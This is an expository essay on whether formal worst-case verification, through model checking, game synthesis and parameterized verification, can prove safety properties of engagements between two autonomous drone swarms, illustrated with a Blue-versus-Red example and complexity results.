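# Worst-case verification of swarm-versus-swarm engagements and its limits of scale

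## What a worst-case guarantee claims, and what a second swarm adds

Worst-case verification means trying to prove that a system keeps a stated property whatever its surroundings or opponent do. Engineers use it on computer hardware, communication protocols and control software, where even a rare failure may be unacceptable. A swarm is a group of robots, often small drones, whose collective behavior comes from simple rules that every member follows. In a swarm-versus-swarm engagement, two swarms fight each other. The open question is whether a proof can cover an engagement between two large swarms, or only the behavior of individual robots within it.

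No battlefield is yet dominated by fully autonomous drones. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) says it is plausible that hundreds to thousands of them will operate in that war within a few years. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that the Ukrainian company Swarmer has tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

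Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the usual safeguards are poorly suited to clashes between swarms. Neither side can test the interaction beforehand without the opponent's software, and they expect no state to open its weapon software to inspection. The exchange may also run too fast for people to correct. Control software would have to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, even if the supposed rocket flame is a glint of sunlight. The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes a five-on-five test by Chinese engineers in which the defending drones destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, in which high-speed trading algorithms played an essential part and automatic circuit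 breakers suspended trading. Hostile states have no common authority that could halt an exchange between them in the same way. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the interaction of fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable, and they argue for a ban.

An engineer can prove some things about a system without being able to predict its behaviour. For example, proving that a lift never moves with its doors open doesn't require predicting which floors people will call it to. A worst-case guarantee likewise rules out certain outcomes without predicting the course of events. No number of tests can do this. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a meeting of safety researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others. According to the report, testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, statistical methods give only probabilistic ones, and formal verification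 gives real guarantees but "suffers from serious scalability challenges".

### Models, states and exhaustive checking

A proof is about a model, which is an exact but simplified description of the conditions a system can be in and the rules by which it moves between them. In a model of a swarm, the local state is the condition of one unit, and the global state is the combined condition of all units and their surroundings at one moment. A safety property states that something bad never happens, which in a model means that the system never enters any of a specified set of global states.

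In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote such properties for robots that fetch and store coats in a public cloakroom. No robot may ever enter a red zone in front of the fire exit. At most one robot at a time may enter the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery site at any time. The last two are properties of the group, so inspecting a single robot cannot show whether they hold.

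Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks whether a formal model has a given property. In its simplest form, the tool starts with every possible initial global state, finds every state that can follow in one step, and repeats this from the new states until no more turn up. If any of these states is bad, the tool prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds in every run of the model, and the engineer has a worst-case guarantee.

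Model checkers can also calculate probabilities. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 1,000 simple simulations of five robots, measured how often robots were in each state, and built a probabilistic model from those frequencies for their model checker. This suits a cloakroom because no robot there is trying to block the exit. Frequencies from past trials are much less informative against an opponent, who can look for a rare case and cause it deliberately. A worst-case guarantee therefore assigns no probabilities to the opponent's behaviour.

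### Blue, Red and three properties

Take two forces. Blue, whose behavior somebody wants to verify, has n drones. Red, the opponent, has m. Each drone is in one of five local states: patrol, pursue, engage, return or destroyed. The rest of the global state records where the drones are, which of them have received orders, and how many Red drones have reached a site that Blue defends. Blue's designers would like to prove three things:

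1. No Blue drone leaves its assigned area.
2. A recall order reaches every surviving Blue drone.
3. At most r Red drones reach the defended site.

Property 1 is a claim about a unit. Red can still affect whether it holds, for instance by using a decoy to lure a pursuing drone across the boundary. But a rule in the drone's program to break off pursuit at the boundary may be enough to guarantee the property whatever Red does. In that case, the proof needs to cover only one drone and its immediate inputs.

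Property 2 concerns Blue's own swarm. Without a deadline it is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen, so no finite stretch of the fight can refute it. With a deadline of, say, ten seconds, it becomes a safety property, and the bad state to rule out is a drone still flying uninformed when the time is up. If the drones pass the order from neighbor to neighbor, Red can break the chain by destroying the drone in the middle, so the proof has to consider how the surviving drones stay connected. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), which deals with properties inside a single swarm, reports 140 outdoor flights in six swarm deployments, with drones that ran collision checks on board.

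Property 3 is a claim about the engagement, so its truth depends on what both forces do and how many drones each has. No rule inside a single Blue drone can guarantee it. A second swarm changes the problem most here. A swarm alone in a cloakroom has to deal with obstacles and accidents, but Blue also has to deal with Red, whose behavior Blue's designers did not write and may target weak points in Blue's program. The designers also may not know how many drones Red has.

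A full guarantee for a Blue program B, a property P and a stated set A of things that Red can do has this form:

$$\forall n\;\;\forall m\;\;\forall s \in I_{n,m}\;\;\forall \rho \in A_m:\;\; \text{every global state that } B \text{ and } \rho \text{ can reach from } s \text{ satisfies } P.$$

Here $I_{n,m}$ is the set of starting positions for n Blue and m Red drones, and $A_m$ is the set of behaviors that A allows m Red drones. The property must hold for all force sizes, starting positions and permitted Red behaviors, at every moment of every resulting fight. Much of the literature proves a narrower claim that limits one or more of these ranges to a few cases or a single one.

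The range of swarm sizes is the hardest to cover by brute force. A designer can run a model checker on three drones against three, then four against four, but the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of drones, and there is always a larger size to check. As *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) points out, plain model checking can never establish a property for arbitrarily many agents. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore leaves the number of agents unspecified and checks whether a bad state, such as two agents in a restricted area at once, is unreachable however many agents there are. General algorithms exist for only some questions of this kind.

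Property 3 also needs to specify which force sizes it covers. Suppose one Blue drone can stop at most k Red drones before its battery runs out, and Red drones that aren't stopped fly on to the site. Then n Blue drones can stop at most kn Red drones, and any Red force larger than kn + r breaks the property, however good Blue's program is. The property is therefore false as a claim about all n and all m. A version worth proving either restricts the pairs of sizes, for example to m no larger than n, or lets r grow with m. Either version still covers infinitely many pairs.

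Chance causes a similar difficulty, because a model that allows any shot to miss also includes a run in which every shot misses and Red gets through. To prove anything about property 3, the modeler must either assume a limit, such as a maximum number of misses in a row, or use probabilities for Blue's own weapons. Gaertner (2013), in *UAV Swarm Tactics*, used probabilities for both sides. He simulated 50 Blue drones against 50 Red ones, with each side protecting a high-value target, and estimated Blue's probability of success under different tactics. Such estimates can help a commander choose between tactics, but they do not bound what Red could do with tactics outside the simulation.

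### Checking a program and asking whether one exists

Verification checks whether a particular Blue program keeps the property against every permitted Red behavior. Determining whether any such Blue program exists means solving a game. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) describes the difference by the number of players. The game has two players while the controller is still to be chosen. Once the controller is fixed, only the environment has choices left, so verification is a game with one player.

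For a large class of properties, a fixed program can be verified against every strategy Red might follow without listing those strategies. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi study open systems, whose behavior depends on choices made by their environment. They call a property universal if it makes a demand on every possible run, as safety properties do. A universal property needs to be checked only against the maximal environment, which leaves every choice open at every step. Any other environment only removes runs, and removing runs cannot violate a demand on all runs. In the example, the designer combines Blue's program with a Red force that may make any permitted move at any time, then searches the reachable global states once. The difficulty of this search depends on the number of states and does not increase with the sophistication of Red's strategy.

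Hiding information from Red also does not help the proof. Kupferman and Vardi show that for universal properties, the answer is the same whether or not the environment can read the system's internal variables. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the possibility that a Red force that knows nothing of Blue's plans makes the damaging move by luck.

The shortcut fails for properties about what remains possible. Kupferman and Vardi's example is a machine that dispenses ham or cheese sandwiches on request. It can always eventually serve ham if all choices are open, but it never will if nobody in the queue likes ham. For Blue, a similar claim would be that a surviving drone always has some way home, which can be true when Red's choices are left open and false against a Red force that closes every route. Such claims are harder to check. In the branching-time logic CTL, a standard language for them,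 the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the property and, if the environment cannot observe everything, with the size of the system too. The three properties of the running example, with a deadline on the recall order, are all of the easier kind.

In the game, the algorithm looks for Blue's program. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) defines a winning strategy as one that guarantees victory whatever strategy the environment uses. Computer scientists call the search for such a program synthesis. According to *Synthesis in Distributed Environments* (2017), a synthesis algorithm either produces a program that meets the specification or determines that none exists.

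A negative answer therefore means something different in model checking than in solving a game. A counterexample from a model checker shows that one program fails, and a better one may pass. If the game has no winning strategy for Blue, no reprogramming will help, and Blue needs more drones, better hardware or a weaker property. The answer can also depend on the starting position, since Blue may be able to hold the site from one formation but not another. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation* notes that even from a losing position, a violation is not certain unless the environment, here the opponent, chooses its moves against the controller in use.

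The standard game has one system player and one environment player, both with a complete view of events. Treating Red this way is safe, because a Blue program that holds against a perfectly coordinated, all-seeing Red also holds against a Red with the same moves but less coordination or information. Treating Blue this way is riskier, because the winning strategy may require a drone to react to something that only a distant companion can see, which a real swarm might be unable to do.

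### What Red is allowed to do

Both questions depend on the set A, the adversary model. A has to exclude some behavior, because if Red drones could fly at any speed or appear anywhere, they could be at the site before Blue moved, and property 3 would be impossible to guarantee. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) describes victory over every possible environment as too strict a requirement for most applications, and adds an assumption about the environment's likely behavior. Verification also uses assumptions, in what *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the assumption/guarantee style, where the system assumes that some properties hold and in return guarantees others. For Red, the assumptions might fix a top speed, a sensor range and a number of shots per drone, and specify whether Red can jam Blue's radio. The recall order of property 2 may be provable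 against a Red force that only shoots but not against one that also jams.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) bases its defense of a protected zone on a nominal model in which attackers take the quickest course. To test whether the defense depended on that model, the researchers also simulated attackers that wove from side to side, came round the flank, or moved partly or wholly at random. In the run they illustrate, the defenders intercepted all ten attackers before any breach, which is property 3 with r equal to zero. The result is encouraging for those four patterns of movement, but a worst-case guarantee would have to cover every path that the attackers' speed and turning limits permit.

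Even a complete proof against A does not cover a Red force that behaves outside it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put it this way in general terms: if the model has the property, and the assumptions hold for the real system in its surroundings, then the real system has the property. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of computer-controlled physical systems, including some about how other agents behave, and found that researchers rarely state such assumptions in precise, testable form. Safety was the most common guarantee in those papers, and it often held only from certain starting conditions.

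An enemy has every reason to violate assumptions that suit Blue, and justifying an adversary model for a real opponent, if it is possible at all, is a hard problem of intelligence and engineering. Scale is a separate problem. Even if Blue's designers knew exactly what each Red drone could do, they would still have to prove their properties for hundreds of drones on each side, or for an unknown number.

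## How the number of states grows when both forces have a fixed size

Suppose Blue's designers know exactly how many drones will fight on each side, so n and m are fixed. If every drone has finitely many local states, the model has finitely many global states, and a model checker can visit them all to determine whether a fixed Blue program satisfies a safety property. In practice, the checker may run out of time or memory before it finishes, depending mainly on the number of global states.

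### Counting the global states

Let each drone, Blue or Red, have k local states. Any drone can be in any of them whatever the others are doing, so the number of global states is

$$k^{\,n+m}.$$

In the running example, each drone has five local states, so a fight with 50 drones on each side has 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69, possible states. A computer checking a billion states a second would need more than 10^53 years to check them all.

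This count treats every drone as an individual. Drone 7 pursuing while drone 12 patrols is one state, and the reverse is another. If all Blue drones run the same program, the distinction makes no difference to how many Red drones get through, and it is enough to record how many drones are in each local state. To count the possibilities, picture the n drones as dots in a row and put k − 1 dividers among them to mark off the local states. Each arrangement of dots and dividers is one possible set of counts. For two forces the number of global states becomes

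$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}\binom{m+k-1}{k-1}.$$

For 50 against 50, each factor is 316,251, and the product is about 10^11 states. A search that checks a million states a second would take about 28 hours.

So far the model leaves out where the drones are. Put them on a grid of 100 cells, and each drone has 5 × 100 = 500 local states:

| Forces | k = 5, individuals | k = 5, counts | k = 500, individuals | k = 500, counts |
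|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 15,625 | 1,225 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 4.4 × 10^14 |
| 10 against 10 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 9.5 × 10^53 | 8.7 × 10^40 |
| 50 against 50 | 7.9 × 10^69 | 1.0 × 10^11 | 7.9 × 10^269 | 9.8 × 10^142 |
| 100 against 100 | 6.2 × 10^139 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 6.2 × 10^539 | 8.6 × 10^231 |

Counting identical units works very well until position matters. On the grid, three against three has more states than 50 against 50 has without positions. Counting only merges states that differ in which drone is which, and there are at most n! × m! ways to relabel the drones. For 50 against 50, it therefore reduces the number of states by a factor of at most about 10^129, however detailed the model is, while the total keeps growing as detail is added. For example, recording whether each drone has heard the recall order doubles k, which multiplies the number of states by 2^100, or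 about 10^30, when drones are tracked individually. With 500 local states for 50 drones, most of the counts are also zero or one, so a list of counts is not much shorter than a list of positions.

These figures include combinations that no fight would reach, and a careful modeler can reduce the totals. If the model doesn't record where wrecks lie, k falls from 500 to 401, which still leaves about 10^260 individual states. A coarser grid reduces the number further, but it also loses precision in the distances that determine whether a shot can hit.

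### Searching without visiting every state

Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only by a swap of identical units. Whenever the tool reaches a state, it sorts the units into a standard order and checks whether it has already reached the sorted version. Merging doesn't affect the result as long as a swap changes neither the permitted moves nor the property being checked. A designated leader breaks the symmetry, and so does a fixed chain of neighbors for passing on the recall order. A square grid has only eight rotations and reflections, so using them reduces the number of states by at most a factor of eight, and only if the defended site is in the middle.

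Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of events when the order doesn't affect the result. If 100 drones far apart each take one step, they can do so in 100! orders, passing through 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of drones that have and haven't moved. All the orders end in the same state, so a tool using this method follows only one and visits 101 states. *STV+Reductions* (2023), which presents a tool for checking what groups of agents can achieve, describes the method as fully automatic when the state explosion comes from interleaved actions. It also notes that researchers have recently extended the method to agents with partial information.

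The saving from partial-order reduction depends on the actions being independent, meaning that neither can block the other and both orders give the same result. A shot is not independent of its target's actions. If Red destroys a Blue drone that is due to relay the recall order, the next drone has the order only if the relay came before the shot, so the tool has to follow both cases. A worst-case model lets every Red drone act at any moment, so each one in range creates more pairs of actions whose order matters. The reduction can still save a lot while the forces are far apart, but it saves least when they are close. It also saves little if the model moves all drones at once on every tick of a clock, because there is then no interleaving to remove.

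Symbolic methods describe a set of states instead of listing its members. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a kind of flow chart that reads the bits of a state in a fixed order and ends in yes or no, with identical parts of the chart merged. The set of all states in which every Blue drone is inside its area may have 10^200 members, but the chart only needs to check the drones one by one. The tool can then compute the successors of the whole set in one operation. How much this saves depends on how regular the set is. Suppose each of 50 Blue drones has to pursue a different Red drone. A chart that reads the assignments drone by drone has to keep track of which targets are taken, and after 25 drones there are more than 10^14 possible sets of taken targets.

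Another method uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver. The tool writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some run of at most t steps ends in a bad state, and the solver searches for one. On the grid, a drone's local state takes 9 bits, so 100 drones over 100 steps need about 90,000 variables, plus some for the drones' choices. Writing down a formula of this size is manageable, but solving it can still take exponential time. Red's moves are also unknowns in the formula, so a solution describes a plan of attack. If there is no solution, the proof covers only t steps. If each step is a tenth of a second, 100 steps are enough for a recall order with a ten-second deadline. Searching for a Blue program is harder to express this way, because the formula then has to alternate between "there is a Blue move" and "for every Red move".

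Symbolic methods have recently improved tools for games between groups of agents too. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for ATL\*, a logic for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. On synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario, its symbolic version was much faster than one that lists states individually. Checking finite runs also took much less computation than checking infinite ones, which suits an engagement that ends when the batteries run out. But when the work is proportional to the number of individual states, each extra drone on the grid multiplies it by 500, so a tool a million times faster can handle only about two more drones.

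### How hard the problems are in general

Complexity theory measures how the effort needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the problem's description, so the choice of description matters a great deal. Fifty copies of one program and the rules of the fight may fit on a few pages, whereas a table of the resulting global states has one row for each state. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table can still be hopelessly slow relative to the length of the shorter description.

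If the input is the short description and Blue's program is fixed, only Red has choices left, and deciding whether a bad state is reachable is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description, though the time may grow exponentially. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Hearn's *Constraint Logic* places one-player puzzles with no tight limit on the number of moves at the same level of difficulty.

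If Blue's program is not yet fixed and a single Blue commander sees everything, the problem is a two-player game. The usual algorithm works backward from the bad states. It marks a state as lost if Red is to move and some move leads to a lost state, or if Blue is to move and every move does, until it finds no more to mark. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, give the time for such games as exponential in the memory needed to work out the next moves, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better. If the commander sees only part of the situation, the time becomes doubly exponential, because the algorithm has to track sets of states that the commander cannot tell apart, and a game with N states has up to 2^N such sets.

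### Why a team is harder than a commander

A single commander with a poor view can reduce everything he has seen to an estimate of the current situation and choose the best order for that estimate. A drone in a team can't do this, because its best move depends on what its companions are about to do, which depends on what they have seen, and the drone may not know that. *Petri Games* (Finkbeiner and Olderog, 2014) gives the example of an alarm system with two stations, A and B. If a burglar breaks in at A and A doesn't contact B, then B can't distinguish the break-in from a quiet night, so it will either stay silent when it should sound the alarm or risk a false alarm on some other night.

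The designers have to choose in advance, for all drones together, what each drone will do after every possible sequence of observations. If a drone sees one of two things at each step, it can have 1,048,576 different histories after 20 steps. With two possible actions after each history, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to choose that drone's actions for the last step alone.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. They studied cooperating agents in a world with chance events and asked whether some joint plan reaches a given expected reward. The input is a full table of states and probabilities, and the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. For one controller who sees everything, the problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. For one controller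 with partial information, it is PSPACE-complete. For two or more agents with separate views, it is NEXP-complete, even if their combined observations would reveal the exact state. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a guessed answer in exponential time, and the hardest of them, including this one, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Because the input already lists every state, this difficulty is in addition to the state explosion.

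The proof uses a floor too large to draw, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side. Two agents are each given a random location and must name the tile there without knowing the other's location. They lose if their answers clash. They can be sure of winning only if they agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole floor, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete. Maximizing expected reward can require a worst-case guarantee here, because the penalty for a clash can be so large that a single losing case makes the expected reward too low. The agents then need a plan that never fails.

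Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, add an enemy team. They ask whether one team has a plan that gives all its members a positive expected reward whatever plan the other team follows. The model is again a table, and the number of steps is limited to the table's size. This problem is in the class NEXP^NP, and with two or more agents on each side it is as hard as any problem in that class. Roughly, an algorithm would guess Blue's exponentially large plan and then use a second solver to check whether Red has a plan that defeats it. Allen, in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, reaches the same class under one notion of rational competition. Memory accounts for much of the difficulty. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the cooperative problem drops to NP-complete if each agent must always react in the same way to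 the same observation.

### Games without a time limit

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases. Reif and Peterson cite their own 1979 result for a game with three players and a fixed, finite amount of memory. Although such a game has finitely many positions, a plan can depend on the entire history, and histories have no maximum length. When two teammates are questioned separately, the rules can force them to agree on an endless pattern, such as the successive steps of a computation, and no algorithm can always predict whether a computation stops.

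They also show that an algorithm exists if the players on the team can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees, although its running time gains another exponential for every rank without a full view of the opponent. For any other pattern of information, some game is undecidable. Two Blue drones on opposite sides of the site can't be ranked this way, because each sees something that the other doesn't. Reif and Peterson show that replacing the whole opposing team, here Red, with a single all-seeing player never changes the answer.

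Of these games, the one in *Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) is closest to a swarm engagement. A red team and a blue team move through a network of nodes. Moving takes time, players see only certain nodes, and a player guarding a passage eliminates any enemy who tries to cross it. Blue wins if one of its players reaches a target node or if it eliminates all of Red. Whether Blue can force a win is undecidable when teammates cannot communicate. The proof uses a carefully built map and assigns a player to each of many components, so the teams grow with the size of the problem. Coulombe and Lynch left open whether the problem remains undecidable with a fixed number of players per team, although the abstract game on which the proof is based is undecidable with only two players against one.

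Radio contact between teammates makes the game decidable only if it carries enough information. In a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication*, Coulombe and Lynch (2022) let the two teammates exchange messages. In each round the opponent gives each teammate one private bit, and each makes a one-bit move. If the channel carries less than one bit per round on average in each direction, the game stays undecidable, because it can be designed so that the teammates must waste their messages repeating useless data to each other. If both can pass on everything about their moves, the game becomes decidable. A jammer that only slows Blue's radio could therefore affect decidability as much as one that silences it.

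### Drones that share everything when they meet

Petri games assume fuller communication. Players are tokens moving through a diagram. They learn nothing about each other while apart, but when two take part in the same event, each learns the other's whole history. Finkbeiner and Olderog showed that with one opposing player and any bounded number of system players, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether the system players can avoid a bad place. This is about as hard as solving an ordinary two-player game with full information.

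Property 3, which allows at most r Red drones at the site, concerns a combination of places. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (Finkbeiner, Gieseking and colleagues, 2021) proves that games with forbidden combinations are also decidable against one opposing player. But if the team must reach a good combination and avoid the bad ones until then, the problem is undecidable even with only two system players and one opponent. An example of such a goal is to get every surviving drone home with no breach before that.

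With more players, the problem becomes hard again, even for pure safety. Hannibal (2023), in *(Un)Decidability Bounds of the Synthesis Problem for Petri Games*, counted the players on both sides together. The problem is NP-complete with two players and in NEXP with up to four. With six or more, it is undecidable even if the only aim is to avoid individual bad places. If all of Red were merged into one player to get back to the decidable case, a Blue drone that met this player in the Petri game would learn everything that any Red drone had ever done. The resulting Blue program could then depend on information that no real drone would have.

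### Where particular systems are easier

All the undecidable cases involve finding a Blue program with unlimited memory, but real drones have finite memory. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) study coalitions that face adversarial agents when probabilities are only roughly known. With partial information and perfect memory of the past, the problem is undecidable even without chance events. A fixed memory limit makes it decidable, with complexity well below NEXP in several of their cases, but a negative answer then rules out only programs within that limit. The results are theoretical so far, and Berthon and colleagues consider it too early to implement robust methods of this kind for multi-agent systems.

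Complexity classes also describe the hardest instances of a problem, and a particular engagement may be much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found classes of team problems ranging in complexity from NEXP to P, and gave polynomial-time algorithms for two useful kinds in which the team works toward a goal. The hardness proofs rely on large tilings and purpose-built mazes, and a fight over open ground may contain nothing like them.

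Splitting an engagement into separate fights can greatly reduce the number of states. Suppose that 50 against 50 on the 100-cell grid splits into 25 fights of two against two, each within its own four cells. Each drone then has 20 local states and each fight has 20^4 = 160,000 global states, so a model checker can cover all 25 fights by checking 4 million states instead of 10^270. But Red has no reason to keep the fights separate, so Blue can rely on the smaller figure only if something Red can't change, such as terrain or range, keeps the drones in their cells.

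## Proofs about swarms of any size: what can and cannot be decided

Parameterized verification drops the assumption that n and m are fixed and tries to settle every pair of sizes at once. It starts from agent templates, where a template is one program of which every unit of a kind is a copy. An engagement needs a Blue template B, a Red template R and a local state q that no unit should ever enter. The problem is then to decide whether

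$$\exists n\;\exists m:\;\; \text{some run of } n \text{ copies of } B \text{ and } m \text{ copies of } R \text{ puts a unit in } q.$$

If no such n and m exist, the property holds for every pair of sizes. An engineer who checks one pair after another will eventually find a violation if there is one, but otherwise will never finish. An algorithm must also be able to stop and declare the system safe.

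### Why no general algorithm exists

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, showed that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite-state systems, whether some system in the family can reach a bad state. Their argument uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape. System number n simulates a given machine for n steps and enters a bad state if the machine halts within that time. Each system has finitely many states because the machine can visit at most n + 1 cells of its tape in n steps. Some system in the family reaches the bad state exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts.

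Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet (2026), in *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games*, a paper on games against an unknown number of opponents, point out that this proof uses a single agent whose description depends on n. A swarm instead grows by adding drones that run the same program. But Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches a proof that works for rows of small, nearly identical units. Each unit simulates one cell of the tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's control state. It also exchanges messages with its left and right neighbors. Some row reaches the halting state if and only if the machine halts, because a halting machine uses only finitely many cells and a long enough row can hold them all.

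In this proof, each unit must be able to identify its neighbors. Esparza explains that this amounts to giving each unit an identity, usually a number from 1 to n, which its program can use in instructions such as "send this to unit i + 1". A swarm in which drone i passes the recall order to drone i + 1 has this structure. A particular relay may still have an easy proof, but no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program written for such a chain.

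### Identical drones that meet in pairs

*Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (German and Sistla, 1992) studies units that have no identifying numbers or neighbors. At each step, either one unit changes its local state or two units meet and change state together, which is called a rendezvous. What a unit does depends only on its local state, so it is enough to count the units in each state. Counting replaces infinitely many systems, one for each swarm size, with a single system that has a fixed number of counters, whereas for forces of fixed size it only shortened the list of global states.

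The model fits two forces if Blue's program is fixed and Red is again the maximal environment, with a template that permits every action in the adversary model at every moment. With five local states per drone, the two forces need ten counters. Checking property 1, that no Blue drone leaves its area, requires an eleventh, for Blue drones outside their areas. A sighting moves one Blue drone from the patrol count to the pursuit count. A hit moves one Red drone from its current count to the destroyed count.

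Such a system of counters is a Petri net, or equivalently a vector addition system with states (VASS). Counters can go up and down but not below zero, and a move is possible whenever the units it needs are available. The safety question becomes one of coverability: whether any run reaches counts at least as large as a given target. For property 1, the target is one drone outside, with any numbers elsewhere.

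Esparza's survey gives a short algorithm for the case where all drones of a force start in the same local state. It keeps a set of local states that units can occupy, beginning with the starting states. In each round, it adds every state that a unit can enter from a state in the set, either by its own move or by meeting other units whose states are also in the set. It stops when a round adds nothing.

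Suppose all drones start on patrol and a retreating Red drone can lure a pursuer over the boundary. The first round adds pursuit for Blue, since a patrolling drone can sight a hostile. It also adds every Red state except destroyed, since Red's behavior is unrestricted. In the second round, a Blue drone in pursuit meets a Red drone in retreat and goes outside, so the program is unsafe. If a new rule makes Blue drones turn back at the boundary, the set holds all ten ordinary states after three rounds, the fourth round adds nothing, and "outside" never appears. This proves property 1 in this small model for all n and m.

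The algorithm gives the exact answer because any number of units can copy what one unit has done. If one drone can get into a state, then in a larger fight a thousand can, so the algorithm can ignore the possibility of running out of drones. On the grid of 100 cells, Blue and Red have 500 local states each. The algorithm needs at most about 1,000 rounds and checks about 500,000 pairs of states in each, or 500 million in all. The corresponding model of 50 against 50, which tracked drones individually, had about 10^270 global states. German and Sistla's polynomial-time method likewise covers any fixed number of classes with arbitrarily many units in each. Leaving the number of participants open can thus make a problem easier, as *Checking Presence Reachability Properties on Parameterized Shared-Memory Systems* (2023) also notes.

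### The price of one special unit

Copying fails if some unit is the only one of its kind, such as a single Blue command drone. German and Sistla called such a unit the control process, and their algorithm for systems that include one takes doubly exponential time. Coverability is then EXPSPACE-complete. Unlike PSPACE, EXPSPACE allows memory to grow exponentially with the length of the description. Esparza and *Checking Presence Reachability Properties* give the same bound, and both report that the problem takes only polynomial time without a control process.

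Two older results, which Esparza cites, explain the bound. Rackoff proved that if a bad state is reachable, some run of at most doubly exponential length reaches it. Lipton built Petri nets of size about n² that can count to 2^(2^n), which has 309 digits when n = 10. The smallest fight that exposes a fault in Blue's program may therefore need more drones than anyone could build. An algorithm that covers swarms of every size would correctly report such a program as unsafe, even though no fight that could actually take place would trigger the fault. In that case, a proof for swarms up to a stated size would be more useful to Blue's designers than a verdict on every size.

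Real instances can be much easier than the worst case. Esparza reports that researchers have used coverability algorithms to verify many multithreaded programs. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* analyzes a small engagement in which one robot cannon defends a position against an unknown number of robots. The attackers must pass through waypoint A or waypoint B. The cannon uses an electromagnetic pulse to keep them out of A and fires at any that gather at B. This plan works against any number of attackers if each blast destroys every robot at the waypoint. If a blast may destroy only one, then when two robots arrive together, one could get through. The paper's method searches backward from the bad states, and it is guaranteed to finish if the conditions on actions and the description of the bad states have a restricted form called locality.

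### Who hears a message

The cost also depends on how units communicate. Esparza's survey compares several mechanisms for finite-state units:

| Communication | All units start alike | One special unit at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between numbered neighbors | undecidable | undecidable |
| Broadcast that every unit receives | decidable, at extreme cost | decidable, at extreme cost |
| Shared memory with a lock | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
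| Meetings in pairs | polynomial time | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Shared memory without a lock | polynomial time | NP-complete |

A radio recall order guaranteed to reach every Blue drone is a broadcast, while an order passed from drone to drone is a series of pairwise meetings. Broadcast makes identical drones more powerful because it lets them choose a leader. The first drone to transmit "I lead" takes command, and all the others hear it and become followers. Drones that only meet in pairs can't do this, because a second drone can always make the same move as the first.

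Broadcast systems are decidable because a backward search from the bad states has to stop. If Blue's program can fail from some vector of counts, it can also fail from any larger one, so the algorithm needs to store only the smallest dangerous vectors. Any infinite list of these vectors contains one that is no larger in any component than a later one, so new minimal vectors must eventually run out. According to Esparza, however, the running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes every tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) extends decidability to systems whose units coordinate through agreement protocols. The result needs further restrictions if moves also depend on the other units' states.

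### Why numbers don't protect Blue in these models

In all the decidable models in the table, adding a unit never rules out behaviour that was possible without it. The extra unit can stand idle, or in a broadcast system change state along with the rest, while the other units act as before. This makes the algorithms possible, but it creates a difficulty for property 3, which allows at most r Red drones at the defended site.

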